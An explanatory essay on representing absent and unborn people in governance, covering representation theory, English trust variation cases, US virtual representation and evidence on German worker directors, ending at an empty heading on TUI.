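# Proxies for absent and unborn people in corporate governance

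## Who counts as absent, and what it takes to represent them

A proxy for absent people is someone who speaks or decides for them in a company, court or government because they cannot do so themselves. The absent may be unborn, live far away or not know that a decision concerns them. Some proxies act for rivers, forests or animals. Courts have long appointed guardians for unborn heirs. Since the early 1990s, a growing number of democracies have set up public offices for future generations. Two artificial intelligence developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have each given a body with a public mission the power to choose company directors.

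An absent party is anyone affected by a company's decision who has no voice in it. A guardian body is a board, trust, committee or office whose task is to act as proxy for absent parties. "Stakeholder" is a wider term that covers everyone who affects a company or is affected by it, including investors, who have plenty of voice. The political scientist Michael Rose (2024) points out in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* that "proxy" is also a statistical term for something measurable that stands in for something that can't be measured. The comparison fits the unborn well because nobody can consult them, so a proxy can only work from a constructed picture of their interests.

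### How a company is run

A company's shares usually carry votes, which shareholders use to elect a board of directors. The directors set the company's direction and appoint or dismiss its chief executive, while managers run the business from day to day. Shareholders who dislike the result can elect other directors or sell their shares.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else or for a stated purpose. In the United States, this has usually meant acting for the shareholders. The law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) describes the traditional duty as maximising value for them. A family living beside the company's factory has no vote in the company, and no director owes that family loyalty. Environmental and safety laws may protect the family, but they don't give it a say in the board's decisions.

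In August 2013 the legislature of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, added a form of company with a looser link to shareholders, the public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company that names one or more public benefits in its founding document, the certificate of incorporation. The law as enacted required a PBC's managers to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The current Delaware Code places this duty on the board.

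Directors of a PBC must weigh the neighbours' interests, but the neighbours have no claim against them if they fail to do so. According to the statute's text in Justia's *2018 Delaware Code* (2018), the public benefit provisions create no duty to a person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders with a large enough holding may sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and shareholders still elect the board.

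### Strangers, descendants and rivers

Absent parties differ in how absent they are. Living people with no say in a company's decisions, such as villagers downstream of a mine in another country, could state their opinions if anyone asked. A proxy can visit them, and they can complain if the proxy gets their views wrong.

Future people offer no such check. Danielle Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, distinguishes them from today's children, since public debate often confuses the two. Children already exist and will soon speak for themselves. They are also imperfect stand-ins for the unborn. For example, Iñigo Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, in *Enfranchising the future*, note that young people now alive may prefer climate adaptation, which would help them within their lifetimes, to emissions cuts, whose benefits come much later.

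Nature is even harder to represent, because a river has no preferences to discover. The political theorist Robert Goodin, whose work Zwarthoed surveys, proposes that citizens who sympathise with animals and nature count those interests among their own, much as parents do with their children's. These citizens could then act as proxies for nature, but they would be the ones deciding what is good for the river.

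Under Goodin's "all-affected interests principle", everyone whose interests a decision will probably affect should have the right to take part in making it, which is one reason to give these parties a proxy. The principle is unmanageable if taken literally, because future people may vastly outnumber the living, and if each had a vote, their interests would outweigh every present concern. One solution Zwarthoed considers is to keep the electorate as it is but limit its power, for instance by giving representatives of future people a veto.

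The other answer appeals to justice between generations: proxies exist to secure a fair distribution between them. On this view, an advisory committee is good enough whenever it secures the same result as a veto, and it is acceptable to abolish a proxy that achieves nothing. But if proxies exist because affected people have a right to share in power, an advisory role is not enough, however well it works. Both arguments developed in debates about parliaments, and Zwarthoed ends by urging researchers to ask how firms might represent future people. The argument from justice seems to apply more easily to companies, because they can harm people but do not claim to give everyone they affect an equal say.

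### What the unborn cannot do

Most accounts of political representation start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). In her simplest definition, to represent is to "make present again" someone who is not literally there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the two formal conditions around which she organised the idea. Authorisation is how a representative obtains the position, for example through an election. Accountability is the ability of the represented to punish a representative who fails them, typically by voting for someone else.

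Pitkin thought that a good representative, besides meeting the formal conditions, acts in the interest of the represented and stays responsive to them. This leaves room for independent judgment. A delegate carries out instructions, whereas a trustee decides what is best and may depart from what constituents say they want. But even a trustee's constituents can object.

Unborn people cannot meet either formal condition, because they cannot appoint anyone and cannot dismiss or even criticise the person who claims to act for them. By the time they can complain, their representative will have retired or died. Drawing on Pitkin, Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey add that a ward does not act through a guardian in the way that Americans can say they have acted through Congress when it passes a law. On the strict view, then, a person who speaks for the unborn is some kind of guardian or advocate and does not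 represent them.

In *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, the political scientist Maija Setälä (2024) extends the difficulty beyond elections. Living farmers can object when someone misdescribes what they want. This informal correction is often weak, especially for marginalised groups, but the unborn cannot provide it at all. Setälä distinguishes two resulting failures. One is misrepresentation, a failure of judgment in which the speaker gets future interests wrong through ignorance, bias or design. The other is negligence, a failure of motive in which people may describe future interests accurately but ignore them because acting on them would require sacrifices now. Careful discussion can help with misrepresentation, but Setälä expects it to help less with negligence.

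Another worry, which Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey attribute to the philosopher Anja Karnein, is that representatives of future people will find the role a convenient way to advance their own agenda. This worry applies fully to corporate boards. A director could defend either heavy spending on research or deep cuts to it as a service to future generations, and no one from those generations could contradict the director.

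### Representation without an election

One line of reply denies that representation depends on elections. Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2006) treats representation as a claim that some people make and others accept or reject. In Saward's formula, a maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is a portrayal of a real group, the referent. In one of Saward's examples, someone claims to western politicians that the singer Bono symbolises the needs of debt-ridden societies. The politicians may accept the claim even though those societies never elected Bono.

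Saward's account makes sense of a commissioner for future generations, who plays a political role despite having no voters. It does less to show that the commissioner performs that role well, and Saward offers it as an aid to analysis, without prescribing who should represent whom. On this account, people can check claims to represent them by objecting to how they are portrayed. Unborn people cannot object, so living people have to do it for them.

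Andrew Rehfeld, whom Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey also discuss, argues that a person represents a group when the relevant audience recognises that person as standing in for it. The Supreme Court of the Philippines gave this kind of recognition in *Minors Oposa*, a 1993 case about timber licences, when it let children and their parents sue for "succeeding generations" as well as for themselves. Rehfeld would let the audience use any rule of recognition it likes, but Karnein also requires some real correspondence between the representative and the represented. Companies give a reason to side with Karnein, because the audience in a company is usually the board or the shareholders, whom a proxy may need to oppose.

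In *Rethinking Representation*, Jane Mansbridge (2003) describes something legislators already do, which is to act for people outside their district who have no vote there. She calls this surrogate representation. A politician from one city might speak for members of a minority across the country and feel responsible to them. Mansbridge accepts that this fails the usual test of accountability, but holds that it has its own standards. The surrogate's constituents are alive, however, and can write letters and protest. Extending the idea to the unborn requires relying on interests that the surrogate happens to share with them.

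Mansbridge's later work, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests how representation can work without sanctions. Under a "sanctions model", the represented watch their agent closely and punish bad behaviour. Under a "selection model", they put their effort into choosing someone who already shares their aims, and accountability consists mostly of the agent explaining decisions, as judges do in written opinions. Mansbridge thinks the two models are always mixed, with selection at the core and sanctions at the periphery. Zwarthoed applies the selection model to future people and notes that families already choose nannies this way, as universities do professors.

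Choosing good proxies requires people who care about the future. Living people who neglect it will probably choose proxies who neglect it too, while a proxy adds little if they already care enough. Zwarthoed, who takes this dilemma from the literature, answers that having a proxy can change what people care about, because they have to justify themselves to someone who raises the future at every meeting. This answer rests on a hope about how people will respond, and the evidence from citizens' juries is mixed. One jury in the French region of Poitou-Charentes called for decisions to take account of future generations. In Maryland in 2002, five of the eighteen members of a jury on climate policy opposed American participation in the Kyoto Protocol.

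### Reserved seats and powers of delay

Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren were early advocates of formal representation for future people. According to Rose, they complained in 1983 that democracies had no special institution to provide it, and that elected politicians naturally attend to the citizens who can vote them out. They also doubted that the goodwill of parents and environmental groups would be enough to protect future people.

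In 1996, Andrew Dobson developed the idea into a proposal to reserve some seats in the legislature for representatives of future generations, who would have the same lawmaking powers as other members. Environmentalists would supply both the voters and the candidates for those seats. The voters would act as a substitute electorate, since they care about the unborn and can punish a bad representative on their behalf.

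Kristian Skagen Ekeli (2016), in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, raises several objections. Environmentalists would have two votes where everyone else had one, unless they gave up their ordinary vote, as Dobson suggested they might. The environmental movement would gain a privileged claim to know what future people need, although those people also have a stake in pensions and public debt. And a few seats could not stop a short-sighted majority. The last two objections apply equally to companies, but the first does not, because company votes are allocated by share rather than by person.

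Ekeli has made two proposals. The earlier one, from 2005, keeps reserved seats, perhaps 5 per cent of them, but gives every citizen a second vote with which to fill them. The later one drops special representatives altogether and gives new powers to any third of the ordinary legislators. If they believe that a bill could seriously harm posterity, they may

- delay its final enactment until after the next election, or
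- require a referendum, which would take place between one and two years later.

The minority must first present a plausible case for the harm. The burden of proof then shifts to those who reject it. A constitutional court settles disputes and can refuse a request that looks merely tactical.

This later scheme gives future-minded legislators a real check on legislation and avoids having to decide which group speaks for future generations. Its drawbacks are that it gives judges a good deal of power and depends on a third of the legislature being willing to act, when those legislators still answer to present voters. A board could adopt a similar rule for its directors, but it would have the same weakness, because a third of them would have to be willing to displease the shareholders who elected them.

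### Unknown wishes and uncertain identities

All these schemes assume that a proxy can know what future people will want. People in 2150 may have tastes and technologies that nobody now imagines, and they will disagree among themselves. The usual reply appeals to basic needs. Zwarthoed, following Kavka and Warren among others, argues that people in very different circumstances will still need clean water, breathable air and adequate food. The living also shape the values of the next generation or two through schools and institutions, so those values are partly predictable.

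The reply works well for severe harms and poorly for finer choices. A proxy can oppose poisoning an aquifer without knowing what future people will prefer, but it would need to know their preferences to judge whether they would rather inherit a forest or the wealth from felling it. Karnein objects that respecting people's autonomy means respecting the preferences they turn out to have, which a list of basic needs cannot reveal. It therefore seems sensible for a proxy to be firmest where the harm is grave and hard to reverse, and to claim less authority over ordinary trade-offs.

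A stranger objection is that a policy can change which people will exist. A government's choice between using up a resource and conserving it affects where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive children. After enough time, the people alive are different from those who would have lived under the other policy. A woman born into the depleted world cannot say that depletion made her worse off, because under conservation she would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem and associate it with Derek Parfit's 1984 work. Zwarthoed notes that a proxy who votes on the two policies can therefore say, whichever way the vote goes, that the result served the people who will actually exist.

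In *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), González-Ricoy judges that most philosophers think the problem can be overcome, and sketches one way to do it. On this view, future people can hold rights as a type, meaning human beings as a class, whichever individuals come to exist. Someone who buries leaking waste wrongs whoever lives there later, even without knowing who they will be. Critics can reply that this changes the subject, because the waste harms particular people and not a class. But the view fits a proxy's job in practice, which is to protect whoever occupies a future position. The problem does not arise for living strangers, whose identities no longer depend on the decision.

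### Three questions for every case

Ekeli compares Dobson's model with the later proposal on five points: who may serve, how they get the position, how they are held to account, what powers they have, and which voting rules apply. For guardian bodies in and around companies, three questions cover most of these points.

Absent parties cannot replace a badly chosen proxy the way voters can replace a politician, so it matters more who makes the first appointment. It also matters who renews the appointment and who fills vacancies, because a body that starts out independent can lose that independence one seat at a time.

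The proxy has to answer to someone living. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, political scientists whose work is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, list several ways to constrain people who never face an election. A superior can dismiss them, a funder can cut their budget, a court can penalise them, and peers or the public can damage their reputation. A guardian body that depends on the company for its money and information may answer to the managers in practice, regardless of its charter.

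A proxy's powers can range from giving advice to delaying a decision or vetoing it. Rose searched the world's liberal democracies for public bodies that bring future generations' interests into government or parliament, and found 25. These bodies could usually voice those interests, but often they could do little when governments ignored them. The instruments that Rose counts as "hard power" include the right to go to court, a veto that suspends a decision, and recommendations that officials must answer in writing if they don't follow them. The board of a public benefit corporation has more power than any of these bodies, since it can halt a product outright, but the shareholders choose its members and can replace them.

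## Guardians for unborn heirs in trust law

Family trusts are the oldest setting in which people regularly represent the unborn, and in English law a judge usually makes the final decision. In a trust, a settlor gives property to trustees, who must manage it for the beneficiaries. The settlor does not have to name every beneficiary. A grandmother can leave money to "the children of my son", and that class stays open for as long as her son may have another child. A child born ten years later takes a share on the same terms as the eldest.

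A trust is hard to change when its class of beneficiaries is open, meaning that new members can still join. Under the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries who together own the whole fund can end the trust or agree on new terms, whatever the settlor wanted. In the High Court case *Susan Mary Harvey & Anor v Pamela Van Hoorn* (2023), Judge Paul Matthews noted that even someone who merely might receive money at the trustees' discretion can block such a deal. An unborn beneficiary can't agree to anything, so the possibility of another grandchild could stop a family from changing its own trust.

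### The Chapman family's tax bill

Sir Robert and Lady Chapman had set up three trusts, mainly for their grandchildren, worth about £77,000 in all. Two of the trusts let the trustees spend income on grandchildren as a group, and because of that provision the family expected to owe nearly £30,000 in estate duty after the couple died. Everyone wanted to remove the provision, but the three grandchildren then alive were minors and more might be born. In the early 1950s, the trustees therefore asked the court to agree to the change on behalf of the children and the unborn.

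In *Chapman v Chapman* (1954), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to change the family's trust. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Simonds, wrote that "it is not the function of the Court to alter a trust" merely because the alteration would help a child. He recognised only a few exceptions. Judges could change the form of a child's property, for instance from money to land, or release income for a child's upkeep. They could also authorise an emergency step to save the trust's property, or approve a compromise in a real dispute. The Chapmans had no dispute, and nobody opposed them. The Court of Appeal had suggested bringing in a barrister to help the court with the opposing arguments.

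Lord Oaksey agreed with his colleagues, but "with the greatest hesitation". He pointed out that adults could cancel a trust that no longer suited them, but a court could not make the same change for children, even when their interests seemed to require it.

The ruling ended a common practice. One speaker in a House of Commons debate recalled that courts had approved changes of this kind until the Lords stopped them (Hansard, *HC Deb 06 December 1957 vol 579 cc768-807*, 1957). The ruling also left the law in an odd state. Lord Conesford told the upper house that a judge could still rearrange a trust of land, or a marriage settlement after a divorce (Hansard, *HL Deb 12 June 1958 vol 209 cc833-56*, 1958). Quoting the government's Law Reform Committee, he asked why a child of happily married parents should be worse off than a child whose parents had divorced.

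### Consent from a judge

Parliament responded with the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958* (1958). In the words of the barristers' chambers XXIV Old Buildings (2017), it gave the court power "to supply the consent of incapable beneficiaries". An application works like this:

- Anyone may propose a change to the trust.
- Adults who are capable of deciding must agree for themselves.
- The court may agree on behalf of children, adults who lack capacity, people who may join a class later (such as a future husband) and "any person unborn".
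- It may do so only if the change would benefit the person for whom it is agreeing, and only if it "thinks fit".

The benefit condition has one exception, for protective trusts. These pay income to a main beneficiary until that person forfeits it, for example by trying to sell the right to it. The trustees may then support a wider group of relatives instead. Before any forfeiture, the court can approve a change without proof that it benefits those relatives. Conesford told the Lords that settlors often included large classes of people in this group without any practical intention of benefiting them.

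This test is stricter than the balancing duty of directors in a public benefit corporation, who may decide that a large gain for investors outweighs a small loss for the neighbours. A judge who finds that a change would harm an unborn beneficiary may not approve it on that person's behalf, however much the rest of the family would gain.

### What counts as a benefit

Most applications are about tax. Lord Simonds supported the 1958 bill but warned that judges would disagree about whether to help families avoid tax. In practice, judges have mostly been willing to help. According to a textbook answer published by Oxford University Press, courts usually ask only whether a scheme is likely to work and to save tax for the people for whom they are consenting.

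The Court of Appeal's *In re Weston's Settlements* (1968) is the best-known refusal. The settlor's family had lived in Jersey for a short time and wanted to move two English trusts there to escape a heavy tax charge. The beneficiaries included children and unborn people. Lord Denning accepted that the move would save money but also considered the children's education and social life. According to the case digest *Re Weston's Settlement Trusts*, he did not think it good for children "to be uprooted from England" simply to avoid tax. He had earlier wanted, in the Court of Appeal in *Chapman*, to give courts a wide power to approve such schemes.

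Denning's reasoning fits the living children much better than the unborn ones. A child born in Jersey cannot be uprooted from England, and the family could have stayed in Jersey whatever the court decided. The case shows that a judge can refuse a profitable scheme on behalf of people who cannot object, and that in doing so the judge can easily substitute his idea of a good childhood for theirs.

Two years later, Mr Justice Pennycuick approved a change with no obvious financial benefit for some of those affected. The will in *In Re Remnant* disinherited any beneficiary who practised Roman Catholicism. One branch of the family was Catholic and the other Protestant, so removing the condition would take away the Protestant children's chance of receiving their cousins' shares. Pennycuick found that removing it would also benefit them, because the condition could divide the family and discourage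 them from marrying Catholics. He treated the dead man's wishes as a serious but not conclusive consideration.

A "benefit" can even include meeting a moral obligation. In *In the Matter of the Will Trusts of Sarah McCullagh (Deceased)* (2018), the High Court in Northern Ireland recalled an English case in which the court, on that ground, let a widow who lacked capacity give up her interests in two family trusts to her adopted daughters for nothing. A court can at least form a view of what a particular widow owes her daughters. Applying the same reasoning to an unborn person would be much riskier, because a court could attribute almost any generous impulse to them.

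Judges also look at how the parties divide the gains. In *Re Van Gruisen's Will Trusts* (1964), Mr Justice Ungoed-Thomas held that an actuary's figures showing a gain for the children and the unborn were not enough. The court also had to consider how much each side gained and how strong its bargaining position was. An unborn beneficiary whose consent is essential has a strong position, and a good representative should use it to secure a benefit.

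### Who argues for the unborn

The judge relies on others to argue for the change. Under the court rules published by the Ministry of Justice, the application must show that the trustees, or the "litigation friends" who conduct the case for the children, support the change as being in the interests of the children or unborn beneficiaries. It must normally include a written opinion to the same effect from the barrister who will appear at the hearing. The court also sees any formal instructions the barrister received.

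In *Swan & Ors v Gibbs & Ors (2020)*, the High Court considered whether changing the Cayzer family's trusts would benefit a child who might never be born. James Cayzer-Colvin was 55 and had two adult daughters. Any further child would share in one of the funds only if born before the elder daughter turned 25, about five months after the hearing. The family wanted the trusts to run for 125 years from the court's order, instead of letting the main one end in about 2050. This meant removing everyone's right to receive capital outright when the existing trusts ended. The court had to assume that a third child would be born in time, however unlikely that was, and ask whether the change would be good for that child. The court decided it would, partly because the father and trustees would probably treat the child like the two daughters, who had both agreed to give up the same right.

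The unborn did not have fully independent representation in either English case. Dominic Gibbs, who considered the plan from their point of view, was himself one of the trustees, and the same firm of solicitors instructed his barrister and the barrister for the other trustees. In *Harvey*, the widow and son who wanted the change instructed the barrister who advised on the position of the unborn. Some courts choose the representative themselves. In a judgment published by BAILII, the Royal Court of Jersey appointed an advocate for the minor and unborn beneficiaries. But in the two English cases the unborn depended heavily on the judge, who had no stake in the outcome and could ask questions that nobody in the family wanted to raise.

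That protection is weaker when the trustees already have the power to do what they propose. In *SwissIndependent Trustees SA v Robert Sofer & Ors* (2024), a trustee wanted to pay the last A$7.5 million of a family's trusts to the adults and close the trusts. Children and unborn descendants, who might have received something at the trustee's discretion, would get nothing. Their separate representative did not support the plan but saw no lawful ground to oppose it.

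The High Court blessed the plan. It asked whether the trustee had actually concluded that the plan was right, whether a reasonable trustee could have reached that conclusion, and whether a conflict of interest had distorted the decision. It did not have to find that the plan would benefit the unborn, because the trustee was using a power it already had and nobody was asking the court to change the trust under the 1958 Act. Judge Matthews gave written reasons partly so that the children and later descendants could learn why their interests had ended.

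### American stand-ins

American courts often appoint a guardian ad litem ("for the suit") to protect someone who can't take part in a particular case. For unborn heirs, the guardian is usually a lawyer, who studies the proposal, may oppose it and reports to the judge. The trust generally pays the fee, and the job ends with the case. The term also exists in Britain. In *McCullagh*, the Official Solicitor, a public officer, was guardian ad litem for the disabled man at the centre of the case.

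A separate guardian is an unnecessary expense if a living relative would make the same arguments. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that the Uniform Law Commission published in 2000 and most states have adopted in some form, therefore allows virtual representation. A living person can represent and bind an unborn one if the two have a substantially identical interest in the matter and no conflict of interest over it.

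Suppose a trust pays its income to Ana for life and then divides the capital equally among her children. Ana has one adult daughter, Maya, and may have more children. If Maya approves the trustees' accounts, her approval can bind any future siblings, because overspending by the trustees would hurt them all equally. But if the trustees offer to pay most of the capital to Maya now, she cannot agree on her siblings' behalf, because her share would grow at their expense.

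This is the real correspondence between representative and represented that Karnein wanted, and the test applies separately to each decision. But families can use virtual representation without going to court, so there may be no independent check for a conflict at the time. A younger brother might discover the conflict only years later. He could then argue that Maya's consent never bound him, though the money may be gone by then.

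The code also lets a court appoint a representative when the existing one may be inadequate. That representative may consider the general benefit to living members of the family, which makes agreement easier but leaves the unborn with an advocate who may not focus solely on their interests.

### Trusts with nobody to complain

All these devices are for trusts that have beneficiaries, even if some are not yet born. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries and exists to do something, such as look after a grave or keep a business independent. English courts have long refused to uphold most private purpose trusts, because nobody could sue the trustees for ignoring the purpose. Charities avoid this problem because the Attorney General can act for the public. Under the Ministry of Justice's rules, the Attorney General must be a party to almost all charity proceedings.

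American law gives an enforcer the right to take the trustees of a purpose trust to court. The Uniform Trust Code generally allows a private purpose trust to last up to 21 years. The trust document names the enforcer, or the court appoints one. Delaware accepts a purpose trust so long as its purpose is not impossible to achieve. It also uses an enforcer but has no 21-year limit, which attracts founders who want a trust to hold shares indefinitely. The Patagonia Purpose Trust and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are both purpose trusts.

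An enforcer's usefulness depends on who holds the role and on the trust's purpose. The settlor usually writes the document that names the enforcer, and can choose a friend of the trustees who may never bring a case against them. A court can find out fairly easily whether trustees have neglected a grave, but it would struggle to decide whether they had neglected "the long-term good of humanity".

### What a company lacks

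A company does not need a judge's consent to make a decision that could harm absent parties. Courts normally become involved only after someone sues, and the people harmed often have no standing to enforce the directors' duties. American judges also tend to defer to directors who acted in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal conflict. This is much closer to the *SwissIndependent* test than to the 1958 Act.

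Absent parties also have no defined interest in the company. The Cayzer judge could compare what a third child would receive under the old trust and the new one. People who may live near a chemical plant in 2090 have no such share, and their interests in health, work and clean water may conflict, so even a willing judge would find it hard to say what they had lost.

Company rules on conflicts of interest mostly protect the company and its shareholders. For example, the law recognises a conflict when a director sells land to the company. But under a 2020 amendment to Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict when the director weighs investors' returns against other people's interests. A director with a fortune in company shares may therefore help decide how much risk strangers should bear to increase the value of those shares,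 whereas Maya could not bind her unborn brother to a deal that enriched her at his expense.

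## Worker directors in Germany

In Germany, employees of larger companies elect some of the directors who oversee the managers. This arrangement, called codetermination, is the best-measured case of directors who do not represent investors. Employees are much easier to represent than unborn people, because they can say what they want and can strike or resign if they don't get it. Codetermination therefore shows what directors who represent groups other than investors can achieve when conditions are favourable.

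### Two boards

A large German company has two boards. The management board runs the business. The supervisory board appoints the managers, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It also has a say in major decisions, and company charters often require its approval for investments above a set amount, as Jäger, Schoefer and Heining explain in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2019).

Worker directors sit on the supervisory board, so they don't set wages directly. Unions and employers' associations negotiate minimum wages for whole industries. Employees can also elect a works council, which shares decisions about matters such as working hours and dismissals.

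Two statutes contain most of the rules on board seats, the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) and the *Drittelbeteiligungsgesetz* (2004), or One-Third Participation Act. The workers' share depends mainly on how many people the company employs:

| Employees | Workers' share of seats | Size of supervisory board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 500 | Usually none | Varies |
| 501 to 2,000 | One third | A multiple of three |
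| 2,001 to 10,000 | One half | 12 |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | One half | 16 |
| More than 20,000 | One half | 20 |

Coal and steel companies have had their own, stronger system of worker representation on boards since 1951. Under the 1976 act, boards are split equally between shareholder and worker representatives, and companies with either of the two smaller board sizes may choose a larger one.

In companies with up to 8,000 employees, the workforce normally elects its directors directly. In larger companies, it elects delegates, roughly one for every 90 voters, and the delegates choose the directors. Employees can vote to switch to the other method. The ballots are secret, and the company pays for the elections. The company is not allowed to hold back the career of an employee who serves on the board.

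Employees can also remove a director early if three-quarters of the eligible voters sign a petition and three-quarters of the votes cast then favor removal. If the director holds a seat reserved for a trade union, the union that proposed the director brings the petition instead.

Worker directors have the same vote as other directors and owe their fiduciary duty to the company, even though only its employees elect them. In Pitkin's terms, they are closer to trustees than to delegates, though they face re-election.

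### Ten against ten

The largest boards have twenty seats. Siemens' *Supervisory Board* page describes one such board, on which shareholders and workers each choose ten members. Under the 1976 act, seven of the ten worker directors must be employees of the company, including at least one from its executive staff, and three must represent trade unions.

An ordinary decision needs a majority of the votes cast. Suppose the ten shareholder directors want to close a factory and the ten worker directors want to keep it open. The first vote is 10–10, so the board votes again. If the second vote is also tied, the chair may cast an extra vote and decide the matter 11–10.

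The rules for electing the chair mean that shareholders can always have that extra vote. The board first tries to elect a chair by two-thirds of its full membership. On a board of twenty, that takes 14 votes, so the shareholder directors would need the support of four worker directors. If no candidate gets two-thirds, the shareholder directors elect the chair and the worker directors elect the vice-chair, who has no casting vote.

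Ten united worker directors therefore can't block anything that all ten shareholder directors support. To win, the worker directors need one shareholder director to vote with them, for an 11–9 majority, or to abstain, for a 10–9 majority. The shareholder directors need no defectors from the workers' side, although one would let them win without a second vote. On a nine-seat board with one-third worker representation, the shareholder directors win 6–3.

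Worker directors have slightly more power over the choice of managers. An appointment needs 14 of the 20 votes in the first round. If it fails, a committee with two members from each side has a month to propose a candidate. Eleven votes are enough in the second round, and the chair's casting vote counts only in the third. The same steps apply to dismissing a manager. These rules let worker directors delay a decision for weeks. Ekeli proposed a similar power for a third of legislators, but their delay could last until after an election.

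Worker directors may have more influence than the voting rules suggest. Jäger and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that supervisory boards often decide unanimously. Shareholder directors might be making concessions before the vote, or worker directors might see little point in voting against a proposal that would pass anyway. Unanimous votes look the same in both cases, so economists have studied wages, investment and share prices instead.

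### What the 1994 reform changed

Until 1994, German stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the supervisory board's seats, however small the company was. The government wanted to abolish this rule for corporations with 500 or fewer employees, while the opposition wanted to keep it. They compromised by abolishing it only for small corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994. Small corporations founded earlier generally still have to have worker directors, while newer ones can't have any unless they grow past 500 employees.

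Jäger and colleagues compared 229 stock corporations founded within two years before or after the cutoff. Older companies might pay differently for reasons unrelated to their boards, so the researchers made the same comparison among 12,639 limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. They also checked that the reform had altered boards. Among listed corporations with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29 per cent of board seats in the older companies and about 3 per cent in the younger ones.

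Wages were nearly the same in the two groups. After adjusting for the kinds of workers each company employed, the estimated effect of worker directors on pay was between 0.4 and 2.3 per cent, and the main comparison ruled out an effect above about 4 per cent. Pay was no more equal within companies that had worker directors, and their employees did not receive a larger share of the gains when a company was more productive.

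The study also tested whether worker directors reduce investment, and found that companies with them had more fixed assets per worker. The estimates put the difference above 50 per cent, but with very wide margins of error. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), a later summary by Jäger and Schoefer, describes capital intensity more cautiously as slightly higher, if anything. In a well-known 1979 argument, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted that codetermination would drain companies of capital. Once an expensive machine is installed, workers with power on the board can demand more of what it earns, and an owner who expects this will buy fewer machines. It seems safe to conclude that worker directors did not cause the collapse in investment that Jensen and Meckling feared.

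This evidence is strong, but it covers only a weak form of codetermination. The companies were mostly small, and fewer than 7 per cent of the younger stock corporations had reached 500 employees. The study compared companies where workers held a third of the seats with companies where they held none, so it can't show what happens when workers hold half. The data also lacked dividends and company valuations, which investors would worry about most.

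### A discount for shareholders

Gorton and Schmid (2000), in *Class Struggle inside the Firm*, studied bigger companies and found a large cost to investors. They started from the 250 largest listed non-financial corporations in Germany and used 902 yearly observations from 1989 to 1993. Some of these companies had to give workers half of the seats and others a third. The market-to-book ratio, which is the stock market's valuation of a company's equity divided by its value in the accounts, was on average 26 per cent lower where workers held half of the seats than where they held a third. A version of the study appeared in an economics journal as *Capital, Labor, and The Firm* (2004).

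The main difficulty is that companies with half-and-half boards are also larger, because the law assigns seats by number of employees. Gorton and Schmid first let size explain as much of the variation in the ratio as it could, then estimated the effect of the board. The discount was about the same in each of the five years, and it also appeared when they measured size by sales, employees or stock-market value. Even so, companies on either side of the 2,000-employee line may differ in ways that these adjustments miss. The 1994 reform allows a cleaner comparison, because whether a company was founded a few months earlier or later is much closer to chance than its number of employees.

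Both findings can be true. Raising the share of worker directors from zero to a third might change little, while raising it from a third to a half might matter a good deal, since a single wavering shareholder director can then decide the vote. Gorton and Schmid suggest that employees may take more of the company's surplus, or may use their seats to resist layoffs and wage cuts in bad times. Either would lower the share price, though employees might reasonably consider either a success. If the discount is real, it is the best evidence that board seats give people other than investors some power.

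### Evidence from other countries

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed the wider research in *What Does Codetermination Do?* and found that codetermination had either no effect or a small positive effect on workers and companies. They also examined ten major codetermination reforms in a study of 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. They detected no change after the reforms in the growth of wages, productivity or income per person, or in labour's share of national income. These country-level estimates are much less precise than those from the German reform, so they do not rule out moderate effects in either direction.

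They offer three explanations for the small effects. Codetermination laws give workers little formal authority, because shareholders can nearly always outvote them. Many European employers already consult their staff informally. And unions and labour laws may already solve some of the problems that worker directors would otherwise address.

More recent findings are mostly similar. In 1991, Finland gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. Jäger and Schoefer report small gains in wages there and larger gains in productivity. Finnish companies can negotiate the form of representation with their workers, and often agree to share information without giving up much control.

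France is a harder test because relations between its unions and employers are more hostile. A 2015 law extended worker directors to companies with at least 1,000 employees in France. In *A Seat at the Table*, Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025) compared companies near that threshold before and after the change, allowing for an older redundancy law that applies at the same size. They found no clear effect on wages, but fewer workers left, and companies used fewer fixed-term contracts and performed no worse.

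In France, too, employee directors had seats on the board but limited access to its committees, where members prepare much of the board's business, according to *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025). The paper found no significant effect on company performance. But *Board-level employee representation and corporate sustainability* (Cavaco, Crifo and Reberioux, 2025) found that employee directors made companies more likely to tie executives' pay to social responsibility targets. The effect was stronger when an employee director sat on the committee that sets that pay.

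The result on executives' pay is relevant to absent parties because social responsibility targets can cover people outside the company as well as its staff. It suggests that directors elected by one group will sometimes help others. That is not a safe assumption when the groups' interests conflict, for example if closing a polluting plant would protect its neighbours but put the workers who elect the directors out of work.

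Other countries continue to adopt versions of the idea. According to worker-participation.eu's *board level employee representation*, Italy passed a law in May 2025 that lets unions negotiate for seats on company boards. Elsewhere in Europe, the company size at which board representation becomes compulsory ranges from 25 employees in Sweden to 1,000 in France and Luxembourg.

### TUI's employees abroad

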